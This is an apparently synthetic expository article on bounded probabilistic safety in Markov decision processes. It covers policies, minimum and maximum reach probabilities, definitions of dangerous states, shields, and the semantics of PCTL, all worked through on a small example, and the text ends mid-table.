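# Safety specifications that bound both probability and number of steps in Markov decision processes

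## Markov decision processes, policies and the probability of a path

A bounded probabilistic safety specification is a requirement on a system that acts under uncertainty, such as a robot or a network protocol. Under this specification, a state counts as dangerous if the system has a probability of at least α of reaching a bad state from there within k steps. For a delivery robot, k might be 20 moves, α might be 1%, and the bad states might be those in which the robot has hit somebody.

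Engineers check such requirements with probabilistic model checking, a family of methods that compute whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a precisely written property. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the field to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct and found this hard for programs running in parallel. Engineers have since applied the methods to many systems, including airbags, pacemakers and spacecraft designs.

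A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model for a system that involves both chance and choice. In *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, Baier, Hermanns and Katoen recall the problem Richard Bellman used to introduce MDPs in 1957. A machine produces perfect or defective items and sometimes breaks down at random, and its owner has to choose whether to inspect it now or wait until a defective item appears.

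### States, actions and labels

An MDP has a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state, and a finite set of actions. Some actions may be unavailable in some states, but every state has at least one available action, so the system never gets stuck. For each state s and each action a available there, the model gives a probability distribution over the next state. P(s, a, s′) usually denotes the probability that taking action a in s leads to s′. The model also attaches labels to states, such as "bad", and one label can cover thousands of states in which something has gone wrong. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, write an MDP as a tuple (S, s₀, Act, P, AP, L), where AP is the set of possible labels and L is the function that gives each state its labels.

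At each step, a decision-maker picks an available action, and the next state is then drawn at random from the distribution for that action. This distribution depends only on the current state and the action, so the state must include anything about the past that still affects the future. Volk and colleagues illustrate this with Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. Their states record the fruit left on each tree, the position of the raven and the result of the die. They leave out the contents of the basket, because the fruit still on the trees already determines whether the players have won. Even this small game has around 22,500 states. The player has a choice only when the die shows a basket, which allows picking any fruit; any other result determines the move.

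The running example has four states. An agent starts in A, where it can wait or leave. Each wait carries a small risk. Leaving takes the agent to C, where its only action is a single crossing with a larger risk.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A (initial state) | wait | A with probability 0.99, B with probability 0.01 |
| A (initial state) | leave | C with probability 1 |
| C | cross | G with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.1 |
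| B (label "bad") | stay | B with probability 1 |
| G (the safe exit) | stay | G with probability 1 |

### Paths and policies

A path is a possible run of the system, written as an alternating sequence of states and actions, where every transition has a probability above zero. A path can be finite or infinite, and the length of a finite path is its number of transitions. For example, A –wait→ A –leave→ C is a path of length two, but A –wait→ G is not a path because waiting never leads directly to the exit.

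The table above is not enough to calculate the probability that an agent starting in A reaches B within two steps. It gives the probabilities of what follows each action, but not how likely the agent is to wait rather than leave. Nothing in the model supports assuming that the agent does each half of the time. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues state formally in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* that one can construct a probability space over the paths of an MDP only after resolving all of its free choices.

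A policy resolves the choices between actions. In the most general definition, a policy σ is a function that takes the finite path so far and returns a probability distribution over the actions available in the last state of that path. Verification texts also call a policy an adversary, a scheduler or a strategy. The definition does not require an adversary to be hostile.

Policies differ in how much of the past they use. A memoryless policy, such as "always wait", depends only on the current state. A history-dependent policy may use the whole path so far. "Wait once, then leave" needs some history because it waits on the first visit to A and leaves on the second. A step-counting policy uses only a little memory, since it depends on the current state and the number of steps left. Such policies are especially useful when there is a time limit. If the limit is two steps, "wait once, then leave"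 is also a step-counting policy, because it waits in A with two steps left and leaves with one step left.

A policy can be randomised whether or not it uses memory. An agent that tosses a fair coin on every visit to A, and waits on heads, follows a randomised, memoryless policy. If it tosses the coin only on the first visit and sticks to the result, the policy is randomised and history-dependent. Volk and colleagues exclude randomisation by defining a policy as a function from paths to single actions, whereas Forejt and colleagues allow a distribution over actions.

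### The Markov chain that a policy produces

Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a model in which each state has just one distribution over next states. If the policy is memoryless, the chain has the same states as the MDP. Under "always wait", A leads to A with probability 0.99 and to B with probability 0.01, and an agent that starts in A never reaches C. Under the policy that tosses a coin on every visit, the distribution from A is the average of those for waiting and leaving, so A leads to A with probability 0.495, to B with 0.005 and to C with 0.5.

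A history-dependent policy needs a larger chain, because the same state of the MDP can call for different actions at different times. The standard construction uses the finite paths themselves as the states of the chain. From a path ρ that ends in state s, the chain moves to the longer path ρ –a→ s′ with probability

σ(ρ)(a) · P(s, a, s′),

which is the probability that the policy assigns to action a after ρ, times the probability that a then leads to s′. Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, draw such a chain for a policy that picks one action on the first visit to a state and a different action on the second. For "wait once, then leave" the chain starts at the path A. It moves to A –wait→ A with probability 0.99 and to A –wait→ B with probability 0.01. From A –wait→ A it goes on to A –wait→ A –leave→ C with certainty.

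Since paths can always grow longer, this chain has infinitely many states. Forejt and colleagues show how to collapse it into a finite chain whenever the policy needs only finitely many memory settings. The policy "wait once, then leave" needs two, one for before the agent has waited and one for after.

### Multiplying along a path

In a Markov chain the probability of a finite path is the product of the transition probabilities along it. Under "always wait", the agent waits twice and survives with probability

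A –wait→ A –wait→ A: 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801.

Under "leave at once", the agent leaves and ends in the bad state with probability

A –leave→ C –cross→ B: 1 × 0.1 = 0.1.

Both numbers are for policies that choose each action on the path with probability 1. If the policy is randomised, the product also includes the probability of choosing each action. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin on every visit to A to decide whether to wait or leave. The probability that it waits twice and survives is 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.245, and the probability that it leaves at once and ends in B is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

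Multiplying probabilities along a path is uninformative when the path is infinite. The probability of surviving n waits in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the single path on which the agent waits for ever and survives has probability zero. The standard solution, which Katoen explains in *Model Checking Meets Probability*, is to take the set of all infinite paths that share a given finite beginning, known as a cylinder set, and assign it the product of the probabilities along that beginning. The probability of an event is then a sum over cylinder sets that do not overlap. Under "always wait", the agent can reach B within two steps either on the first wait, with probability 0.01, or on the second, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The total is 0.0199, which equals one minus the probability of surviving both waits, 0.99² = 0.9801.

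Without a time limit, the sum can have infinitely many terms. Katoen's example is a procedure by Donald Knuth and Andrew Yao that simulates a six-sided die with a fair coin. The shortest route to a four takes three tosses and has probability 1/8, but the process may first go round a loop any number of times, and each round has probability 1/4. The total is 1/8 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 1/6, the chance of a four on a fair die.

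The same kind of sum, taken over two steps, answers the earlier question about A once for each policy:

| Policy | Probability of reaching B from A within two steps |
|---|---|
| Always wait | 0.0199 |
| Leave at once | 0.1 |
| Wait once, then leave | 0.01 |
| Toss a fair coin on every visit to A | about 0.0575 |

The largest value is ten times the smallest, although the model is the same in every row. The smallest value may be misleading, because an agent that waits once and then leaves is still in C when the two steps run out and has not yet made the dangerous crossing.

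### Absorbing states

A state is absorbing if every action available there leads back to the same state with probability 1. In the running example, B and G are absorbing. One reason is that every state must have an action, so modellers give a final state a loop to itself. Volk and colleagues do this for the states in which the Orchard game is over.

There is a better reason to give bad states a loop, and it applies even when the real system can recover. Suppose that B had an action "repair" leading back to A with certainty, and that the agent always waits in A and repairs in B. On the path A –wait→ B –repair→ A, the agent is back in A after two steps, although it has been in a bad state. The probability of being in B after two steps is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, which leaves out the runs that entered B on the first step. If a loop replaces "repair", those runs stay in B, and the probability of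 being in B after two steps is 0.0199, which is the probability of having reached B within two steps.

This works in general because the first visit to a bad state settles whether the path has reached one, and making bad states absorbing changes only what happens after that visit. For Markov chains, Katoen states that the probability of reaching a set of target states within k steps in the original chain equals the probability of being in that set after exactly k steps in the altered one. Every policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, so the argument also applies to an MDP under each policy. But how often the agent enters B, or whether it gets to G after a repair, depends on the transitions that the alteration removes, so a modeller who cares about these questions has to keep those transitions.

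### Choice as something unknown and choice as the agent's own

The definition of an MDP leaves open who or what makes the choices. In verification, engineers usually treat the choices as unknown. Forejt and colleagues list three sources: an environment whose behaviour nobody knows, the order in which parallel components run, and details that the modeller left out. In security models, the choices are often an attacker's moves. A guarantee then has to hold under every policy. In planning, the agent makes the choices, and finding one good policy is enough. In *Probabilistic Model Checking: Advances and Applications*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker describe these as two dual ways of reasoning about the same model. Klauck, Steinmetz and colleagues write in *Bridging the Gap Between Probabilistic Model Checking and Probabilistic Planning* that the two research communities developed their methods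 largely independently. With a limit of two steps, an engineer who does not know how the agent in A will behave must allow for a probability of 0.1, while a planner who controls the agent can reduce it to 0.01.

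## What it means for a state to be dangerous within k steps

The risk in A depends on the policy, so a definition of a dangerous state must specify which policies to consider, the number of steps, and the threshold.

### Bad states, the event and its probability

The definition starts from a set of bad states, which in the running example contains only B. Take a path that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The event "a bad state within k steps", which logicians write F≤k bad, occurs on this path if

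sᵢ is bad for some position i with 0 ≤ i ≤ k.

Position 0 is the state where the path starts, so the event covers k transitions and k + 1 states. *Bidding Games on Markov Decision Processes with Quantitative Reachability Objectives* (Avni, Kurečka and colleagues, 2025) defines bounded-horizon reachability as the set of infinite paths that visit a target within h steps, and bounded-horizon safety as the set of all other paths. Neither definition involves a probability or a threshold.

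The probability of the event depends on the policy. Let pσ(s, k) be this probability when the system starts in s and follows policy σ. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) studies this quantity for neural networks that control a simulated pendulum or a cart with a pole on it. The network determines the policy, and the randomness comes from hardware faults, such as an action that fails to execute or executes twice.

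If the policy is open, there is a largest and a smallest probability:

pmax(s, k) = the maximum of pσ(s, k) over all policies σ

pmin(s, k) = the minimum of pσ(s, k) over all policies σ

Forejt and colleagues use a supremum and an infimum here because there are infinitely many policies and, in general, none of them need reach the extreme value. With a limit on steps, some policy always reaches it, because there are only finitely many deterministic plans for k steps. A randomised policy is a weighted average of such plans, so its probability lies between their smallest and largest probabilities. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) proves that a deterministic policy that counts steps achieves the maximum over all policies, including those that remember the whole history or choose actions at random.

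### Three readings of "dangerous"

Comparing these probabilities with α gives three different properties of a state s.

| Reading | Condition |
|---|---|
| Possibly dangerous | pmax(s, k) ≥ α |
| Unavoidably dangerous | pmin(s, k) ≥ α |
| Dangerous under policy σ | pσ(s, k) ≥ α |

An unavoidably dangerous state is dangerous under every policy, and a state that is dangerous under any policy at all is possibly dangerous.

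Suppose k = 5, α = 0.05, and the agent starts in A. It can decide only how many times to wait before it leaves, so there are six deterministic plans.

| Plan | Probability of reaching B within five steps |
|---|---|
| Leave at once and cross | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| Wait once, leave and cross | 1 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.109 |
| Wait twice, leave and cross | 1 − 0.99² × 0.9 ≈ 0.1179 |
| Wait three times, leave and cross | 1 − 0.99³ × 0.9 ≈ 0.1267 |
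| Wait four times and leave | 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.0394 |
| Wait five times | 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.0490 |

The maximum is 0.1267, which the agent reaches by waiting as many times as possible while leaving enough steps to cross. Waiting once more gives the minimum, 0.0394, because the agent is then in C when the five steps run out. A is therefore possibly dangerous but not unavoidably dangerous. It is also not dangerous under "always wait", but only by a small margin. C has a single action, so its minimum and maximum are both 0.1 and it is unavoidably dangerous. B is dangerous under every definition, and G is not dangerous under any of them.

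The reading based on pmin is useless when an agent can always stop safely. Baheri and Wei study AI agents that act by calling software tools, where a call might delete a database. Their agents can always halt, which hands control to a human and ends the task without harm. So pmin is 0 in every state where the harm has not already happened, and for α above 0 none of these states is unavoidably dangerous. Baheri and Wei therefore bound the maximum probability of harm over all agents that obey a filter on their actions, so that a company can replace the language model behind the filter and keep the guarantee.

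Ruling out policies can only lower the maximum and raise the minimum. If a filter forbids leaving in A, the only remaining plan is to wait five times. The maximum then falls from 0.1267 to 0.0490, so A is no longer even possibly dangerous, and the minimum rises from 0.0394 to 0.0490.

A definition can also restrict the class of policies unintentionally. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) defines the minimum and maximum over memoryless policies only. This does not affect the results for unbounded reachability, where memoryless policies achieve both extremes, as Forejt and colleagues note. But with a limit of five steps, memoryless policies, including randomised ones, give state A a risk between 0.0490 and about 0.1035, while an agent that counts its steps can reduce it to 0.0394. If α were 0.045, this definition would make A unavoidably dangerous even though such an agent could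 keep the risk below α.

The choices in an MDP can represent something other than actions. Bacci and Parker group infinitely many physical states, such as all the angles of a pendulum, into boxes and treat each box as one state of an MDP. The choice in this MDP is which physical state in the box the system is in. They prove that pmax for a box is an upper bound on the failure probability of every physical state inside it. If the bound is below the threshold, all of those states are safe. If it is above, some or all of them may still be safe, and using smaller boxes may show this.

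When a policy has memory, whether a state is dangerous under it can depend on what the agent has already done. Under "wait once, then leave" with k = 2, an agent that has just arrived in A has a probability of 0.01 of reaching B within two steps. After it has waited once and survived, it is about to leave and cross, and the probability is 0.1. With α = 0.05, A is therefore dangerous after the wait but not on arrival. The formula pσ(s, k) assumes that the policy starts afresh in s. For an agent in the middle of a run, one has to include the policy's memory in the state, and for a language model that memory can be the entire transcript.

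### How danger changes with k and α

A path that reaches a bad state within k steps also reaches it within k + 1, so pσ(s, k) ≤ pσ(s, k + 1) for any fixed policy σ. *EigenSafe* (2025) states the equivalent fact for robots, that the probability that the robot has not yet failed never increases with time.

The inequality also holds for the maximum and minimum probabilities, even though the policies that achieve them can change with k. The policy that achieves pmax(s, k) is at least as likely to cause harm when it has one more step, so pmax(s, k + 1) cannot be smaller than pmax(s, k). The policy that achieves pmin(s, k + 1) is no more likely to cause harm within k steps than within k + 1, so pmin(s, k) cannot be larger than pmin(s, k + 1). The set of dangerous states therefore cannot shrink when k increases. Raising α cannot add states to the set, because a probability that is at least 0.05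 is also at least 0.04.

| k | pmin(A, k) | pmax(A, k) | A with α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | not dangerous |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | not dangerous |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | possibly dangerous |
| 5 | 0.0394 | 0.1267 | possibly dangerous |
| 6 | 0.0490 | 0.1355 | possibly dangerous |
| 7 | 0.0585 | 0.1441 | unavoidably dangerous |

When k = 0, the process takes no steps, so the probability of reaching a bad state is 1 from a bad state and 0 from any other, whatever the policy. The dangerous states are therefore exactly the bad ones for every α above 0.

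With α = 0, every state, including G, is dangerous on all three readings, because every probability is at least 0. An engineer who wants to know whether there is any risk at all has to require a probability of "more than 0" instead. A state is then possibly dangerous if some path leads from it to a bad state within k steps, and the exact probabilities don't matter.

With α = 1, a state is possibly dangerous only if some policy is certain to reach a bad state within k steps. In the running example, only B meets this condition, because an agent in A has a nonzero chance of surviving any finite number of waits. If the definition required a probability strictly greater than α, no state would qualify, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

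For thresholds in between, "at least α" and "more than α" differ only if a probability equals α exactly. This can happen because people tend to choose round numbers. If α = 0.1, then C, whose probability is exactly 0.1, is dangerous under "at least" but not under "more than".

### The safe set

The safe set contains the states that are not dangerous, so each reading of "dangerous" has its own safe set. States with pmax(s, k) < α are safe whatever the agent does, and states with pmin(s, k) < α are safe if the agent chooses well. With k = 5 and α = 0.05, the first set contains only G, and the second contains A and G.

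One can also define safety by the probability of avoiding bad states for k steps, which is 1 minus the probability of reaching one. A policy that minimises one probability maximises the other, so starting from A, the highest probability of staying safe for five steps is 1 − 0.0394 = 0.9606. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) bases a shield on this maximal probability, where a shield is a component that keeps an agent from taking actions that are too risky.

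Control theorists have similar definitions. *Probabilistic reachability and safety for controlled discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) describes the set of starting conditions from which a system stays in a desired region with a given probability over a finite horizon. It also shows how to find "maximally safe" policies and applies the method to keeping a temperature within limits.

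Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, define the maximal probabilistic safe set with tolerance α as the set of states whose minimum probability of reaching a bad state is at most α. This resembles the set of states with pmin(s, k) < α, but it includes states exactly at the threshold. A bigger difference is that there is no fixed k, and the probability covers all steps until the system reaches a terminal state. If G is the terminal state in the running example, A is outside the set for α = 0.05, because every policy has at least a 0.1 probability of reaching a bad state. An agent that waits for ever ends up in B, and an agent that leaves has to make the crossing. With k = 5, the agent can wait until the five steps are over. Huh and Yang also define a safe set for a single policy, which is always contained in the maximal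 one, and their learning method enlarges it from one policy to the next.

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) defines "bounded safety" without using probability. A trajectory of at most H states is safe if none of its states violates the specification. A policy is H-bounded safe if it always picks an action that begins a safe trajectory whenever one exists. A violation is inevitable if no safe trajectory exists, which in an MDP amounts to being unavoidably dangerous with α = 1. Bounded safety is very weak when outcomes are random. C has a safe trajectory because the crossing can succeed, and it would still have one if the crossing failed 99 times out of 100. The shield that He and colleagues build is stricter because it samples trajectories from a learned model and replaces the agent's action if the share of unsafe trajectories exceeds a threshold.

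These definitions disagree about A, even with the same threshold of 0.05 and, where there is a limit, the same five transitions.

| Definition | Limit | What counts as safe | Is A safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacci and Parker | k transitions | Probability under one fixed policy is below the threshold | Yes under "always wait" (0.0490) |
| Baheri and Wei | T executed actions | Largest probability under the filter is at most the threshold | No if the filter allows both actions (0.1267) |
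| Huh and Yang | Arrival in a terminal state | Smallest probability is at most the threshold | No (0.1) |
| He and colleagues | H states | At least one safe trajectory exists | Yes |

### What counts as a step, and where counting starts

A trajectory of H states has only H − 1 transitions, so whether steps are counted as states or transitions can change whether a state is dangerous. With α = 0.05, A is unavoidably dangerous within seven transitions, where the minimum probability is 0.0585. A path of seven states has only six transitions, which lowers the minimum to 0.0490, so A is not unavoidably dangerous. He and colleagues use both conventions in one paper, defining a trajectory by its number of states but having their algorithm look H transitions ahead.

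In Avni and colleagues' MDPs, a move to a chosen vertex alternates with a random move to the next one, and both count as steps. One action in the running example therefore takes two steps, so k = 5 becomes h = 10. Baheri and Wei count only the tool calls that an agent executes. The count doesn't increase when the filter blocks a proposal and asks the agent for another.

The danger of an action is a separate quantity from the danger of a state. Cano Córdoba defines it by fixing the action a in state s and allowing k transitions after it:

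pσ(s, a, k) = the sum over all next states s′ of P(s, a, s′) · pσ(s′, k).

This covers k + 1 transitions in total, so comparing an action with the danger of a state within k steps requires k − 1 on the right-hand side. With five transitions, an agent that starts by waiting in A can still keep its risk to 0.0394, but one that starts by leaving has a risk of 0.1 whatever it does later. So leaving is an unavoidably dangerous action for α = 0.05 and waiting is not. This distinction is more useful to a shield than the fact that A is possibly dangerous.

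Some shields compare each action with the best available one instead of using a fixed α. Cano Córdoba allows an action if the best chance of staying safe after it is at least λ times the best chance from the current state. With k = 5, this ratio is 0.9/0.9606, or about 0.937, for leaving in A, so a shield with λ = 0.95 blocks the action and one with λ = 0.9 allows it. In C, crossing is the only action, so the shield allows it even with λ = 1. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* also uses a relative comparison. A relative threshold always leaves the agent at least one allowed action, but it doesn't limit the absolute risk, so the shield may allow a very dangerous action when the best available one is also dangerous.

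A requirement on a system must also specify where the system starts. With k = 5 and α = 0.05, a planner can meet the requirement from the initial state A but not from C, even though C is not a bad state. Bacci and Parker look for the initial states whose failure probability is below a threshold, and they also compute the worst probability over a set of initial states. A requirement on the average over starting states would be weaker. If the agent starts in A or C with equal probability, the lowest average risk it can achieve is about 0.07, which is less than its risk when it starts in C.

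### Steps that differ in duration or cost

Counting transitions treats a wait of a second and a crossing of an hour as equal. Laroussinie and Sproston, in *Model Checking Durational Probabilistic Systems*, give every transition a duration, which is a whole number of time units. If the transitions along a path take d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on, the path reaches a bad state by the deadline c if

sᵢ is bad for some i with d₀ + d₁ + … + dᵢ₋₁ ≤ c.

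If all durations are 1, the sum is i and the condition is the same as before.

Suppose that waiting and leaving take one minute each, crossing takes three minutes, and the deadline is five minutes. An agent can now wait at most once and still finish crossing in time, so the largest probability is 1 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.109. The smallest is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, which an agent achieves by waiting twice and then leaving, because it is still crossing when the five minutes are up.

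We can describe the agent during those three minutes in two ways. In what Laroussinie and Sproston call the jump semantics, the system goes straight from one state to the next and the clock advances by three. In the continuous semantics, it passes through intermediate positions, one for each minute, which is more natural if several components run in parallel. Both give the numbers above, because the agent keeps the label of C until the crossing ends.

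Durations can also be uncertain. Laroussinie and Sproston allow a range, such as two to four minutes, and leave the exact value to the policy. They show that only the shortest and longest durations matter for a deadline of this kind. A short crossing gives the largest risk of reaching B by the deadline, and a long one can delay reaching B until after it.

The same formula works for money or energy. Forejt and colleagues attach non-negative numbers to states and actions, which they call rewards but often use as costs. With a budget c in place of the deadline, a state is dangerous if the system reaches a bad state with probability at least α before spending more than c. This differs from a limit on the expected cost, which is an average over all runs and can be low even if a few runs go very badly. A policy that achieves the maximum or minimum may have to track the remaining budget, as a step-counting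 policy tracks the remaining steps.

A budget may not limit the number of steps if some actions use none of it. If waiting uses no energy, the agent can keep waiting in A on any budget until it reaches B, which happens with probability 1. A is then possibly dangerous for every α, even with a budget of zero. Laroussinie and Sproston exclude such cases by requiring every loop in the model to take some time.

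## Writing the property in probabilistic computation tree logic

A program can check whether A is dangerous only if somebody has written the definition in a language with exact rules. The usual language is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), in which "the probability of reaching a bad state within k steps is less than α" becomes

P<α[F≤k bad].

In a Markov chain, this formula can be read literally. In an MDP, it must hold under every policy. Its negation is easy to misread because it means only that at least one policy violates the bound, not that every policy does.

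### Where the notation comes from

PCTL is based on computation tree logic (CTL), which Allen Emerson, Edmund Clarke and Prasad Sistla developed in the 1980s. CTL treats the possible futures of a system as a tree that branches at every step. An engineer can use it to specify that every path from a state reaches some goal, or that at least one path does. It cannot express that 98% of runs reach the goal, or that they do so within two seconds.

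Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson added probabilities and step limits to computation tree logic in 1994. They were interested in soft deadlines, which a system has to meet with a high enough probability but not every time. One of their examples is a system that has at least a 98% probability of carrying out a service within two seconds of a request. Their logic replaces "on every path" and "on some path" with a probability operator, P. They also gave algorithms for checking formulas, but only on Markov chains, which don't involve choices between actions.

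A year later, Andrea Bianco and Luca de Alfaro extended the logic to systems that combine probability with free choice, such as programs running in parallel. They showed that the time needed to check a formula grows polynomially with the size of the system. The syntax is the same for MDPs and Markov chains, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out, so only the meaning of P differs.

Checking a formula on a given model is now routine. Finding out whether a formula is true in any model is much harder. An engineer might want to know this before building a model, since contradictory requirements have none. Chodil and Kučera (2025), in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, proved that no algorithm can decide this for every PCTL formula on Markov chains, which had been an open question for 30 years. Their result holds even for formulas whose only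 temporal operators are the unbounded F and G ("ever" and "always"). Step bounds help because an algorithm can decide whether a model exists when a formula's truth depends on only a limited number of steps. Chodil and Kučera cite an earlier result that such a formula, if it has a model, also has one in the form of a tree of limited size.

### The grammar

PCTL has two kinds of formulas. A state formula, φ, is true or false in a state, and a path formula, ψ, is true or false on a path. Forejt and colleagues give these rules for building them:

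```
φ ::= true | a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | P⋈p[ψ]
ψ ::= X φ | φ U≤k φ | φ U φ
```

The vertical bars separate alternatives. The letter a stands for any label, such as "bad", and ⋈ stands for one of the comparisons <, ≤, ≥ and >. The threshold p is a number from 0 to 1, and the step bound k is a whole number. X means "next" and U means "until". The rules leave out "or" and "implies" because ¬ and ∧ are enough to define them, with φ₁ ∨ φ₂ written as ¬(¬φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂) and φ₁ → φ₂ as ¬φ₁ ∨ φ₂.

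A requirement on a system is always a state formula. A path formula can appear only inside the brackets of a P, so "X bad" needs a probability bound to become a requirement, as in P≤0.01[X bad]. The formulas on either side of an "until" are state formulas and can also contain a P, which allows requirements about the probability of reaching a risky state.

### When a formula is true

The meaning of a formula follows from the meanings of its parts. In the table, s is a state and s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states along a path.

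| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| true | In every state |
| a | In s, if s has the label a |
| ¬φ | In s, if φ is false in s |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | In s, if φ₁ and φ₂ are both true in s |
| P⋈p[ψ] | In s, if under every policy the probability of the paths from s on which ψ is true is ⋈ p |
| X φ | On a path, if φ is true in s₁ |
| φ₁ U≤k φ₂ | On a path, if φ₂ is true in some sᵢ with i ≤ k, and φ₁ is true in every state before sᵢ |
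| φ₁ U φ₂ | On a path, if φ₂ is true in some sᵢ, with no limit on i, and φ₁ is true in every state before sᵢ |

For example, P≤0.01[X bad] is true in A. An agent that waits is in B after one step with probability exactly 0.01, an agent that leaves is there with probability 0, and any mixture of the two gives a probability in between. The formula is false in C, because the crossing fails with probability 0.1.

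To see how the clause for bounded until works, suppose that a sensor raises an alarm when the agent gets to the crossing, so that C now has the label "alarm". The path formula ¬alarm U≤2 bad is true on the path A –wait→ A –wait→ B, which reaches a bad state after two steps with no alarm on the way. It is false on A –leave→ C –cross→ B, because C comes before B and has the alarm label. With a bound of one step it would be false on both paths, since both take two steps to reach B. φ₁ only has to hold in the states before sᵢ, so an alarm that went off only in the bad state would not make the formula false.

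One can also think of a state formula as the set of states in which it is true. *On the connections between PCTL and Dynamic Programming* (2009) does this and extends the logic to processes with a continuum of states, where computing the set involves solving integral equations. In the running example, P<0.05[F≤5 bad] corresponds to the set that contains only G, which is the safe set for an agent that may do anything.

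What it means for a whole MDP to satisfy a formula depends on convention. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that engineers sometimes require the formula to be true in every state and sometimes only in the initial one. In the running example, P≤0.01[X bad] is true in the initial state but not in every state.

### "Within k steps" and "throughout k steps"

The grammar has no F, but "within k steps" is a special case of bounded until:

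F≤k φ is short for true U≤k φ.

Since "true" holds in every state, the condition on the earlier states is always satisfied. So F≤k bad holds exactly when sᵢ is bad for some i from 0 to k, which is the event in the definition of a dangerous state.

Safety properties are often more natural to write as conditions that stay true. The formula G≤k ¬bad is true on a path if none of the states s₀ to sₖ is bad. On a single path this is the negation of F≤k bad, but the grammar has no negation of path formulas, so ¬F≤k bad is not allowed inside the brackets of a P.

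Moving the negation in front of the P changes the meaning. Suppose an engineer wants to require that an agent in A stays out of bad states for five steps with probability at least 0.95, and writes ¬P≥0.95[F≤5 bad]. This formula is true in A, but it only means that under some policy, the probability of reaching a bad state within five steps is below 0.95.

The correct translation changes the threshold and the direction of the comparison. Under any one policy σ, the probability of G≤k ¬bad is 1 − pσ(s, k), which is at least p exactly when pσ(s, k) is at most 1 − p. As this holds for each policy separately, it also holds for all of them together, which gives the equivalence

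P≥p[G≤k ¬bad] ≡ P≤1−p[F≤k bad].

In A, the maximum probability of reaching B within five steps is 0.1267, so every policy avoids B for five steps with probability at least 0.8733. P≥0.85[G≤5 ¬bad] is therefore true in A, but P≥0.95[G≤5 ¬bad], which the engineer should have written, is false.

P<α[F≤k bad] is equivalent to P>1−α[G≤k ¬bad], and the comparison must stay strict when the property is rewritten this way. With α = 0.1, C counts as dangerous because its risk is exactly 0.1, but it also satisfies P≥0.9[G≤5 ¬bad]. A team that defines danger as "at least 10%" and safety as "at least 90%" would therefore put C in both categories.

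Some versions of the logic can express "always" without the detour. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes a "release" operator in the grammar. The path formula φ₁ R φ₂ means that φ₂ stays true up to and including the moment when φ₁ becomes true, or for ever if φ₁ never does. If φ₁ is "false", the formula therefore means "always φ₂".

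### A formula has to hold under every policy

The words "under every policy" in the clause for P matter most when a formula is false. P≥0.05[F≤5 bad] is true in a state only if every policy has a risk of at least 0.05. The smallest risk in A is 0.0394, so the formula is false there. P<0.05[F≤5 bad] is true only if every policy has a risk below 0.05. The largest risk in A is 0.1267, so this formula is also false there.

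Both formulas are false for A, because each must hold under every policy and A has policies on both sides of the 0.05 threshold. The formulas are therefore not negations of each other, even though any single probability is either at least 0.05 or less than 0.05.

| State | Smallest risk | Largest risk | P≥0.05[F≤5 bad] | P<0.05[F≤5 bad] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0394 | 0.1267 | false | false |
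| B | 1 | 1 | true | false |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | true | false |
| G | 0 | 0 | false | true |

P≥α[F≤k bad] therefore means that a state is unavoidably dangerous. The formula for "possibly dangerous" is

¬P<α[F≤k bad].

Read literally, it means that not every policy has a risk below α, so at least one policy has a risk of α or more. Forejt and colleagues recommend this kind of translation for checking whether a suitable policy exists. Similarly, ¬P≥α[F≤k bad] means that at least one policy keeps the risk below α. With the numbers in the table, this is true in A and G, the states where an agent that chooses well is safe.

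Each state of a Markov chain has only one probability to compare with the threshold, so exactly one of P<0.05[F≤5 bad] and P≥0.05[F≤5 bad] is true. Under "always wait", the risk in A is 0.0490, so the first formula is true. Under "leave at once", the risk is 0.1, so the second is true.

Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, notes that every Markov chain is an MDP with a single action in each state, so formulas that are equivalent on all MDPs are also equivalent on all Markov chains. The converse is false. For example, P≤p[ψ] and ¬P>p[ψ] are equivalent on Markov chains, but on MDPs the first requires the probability of ψ to be at most p under every policy, while the second requires this under at least one policy.

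An engineer who wants to know whether A is safe whatever the agent does should check whether P<0.05[F≤5 bad] is true. Somebody who learned the logic on Markov chains could easily check P≥0.05[F≤5 bad] instead, get a negative answer, and wrongly conclude that the risk is below 5%, although an agent that leaves at once has a risk of 10%. A negative answer for P<0.05[F≤5 bad] can also mislead, if somebody takes it as proof that the agent cannot avoid the danger.

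Some authors use notation that makes the choice of policies explicit. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* has separate operators, Pmax and Pmin, for the largest and smallest probability. *Łukasiewicz mu-Calculus* (2013) marks P with ∀ for "all policies" or ∃ for "some policy". Each formula in the table below applies to F≤k bad.

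| Meaning | Standard PCTL | With Pmax and Pmin | With ∀ and ∃ |
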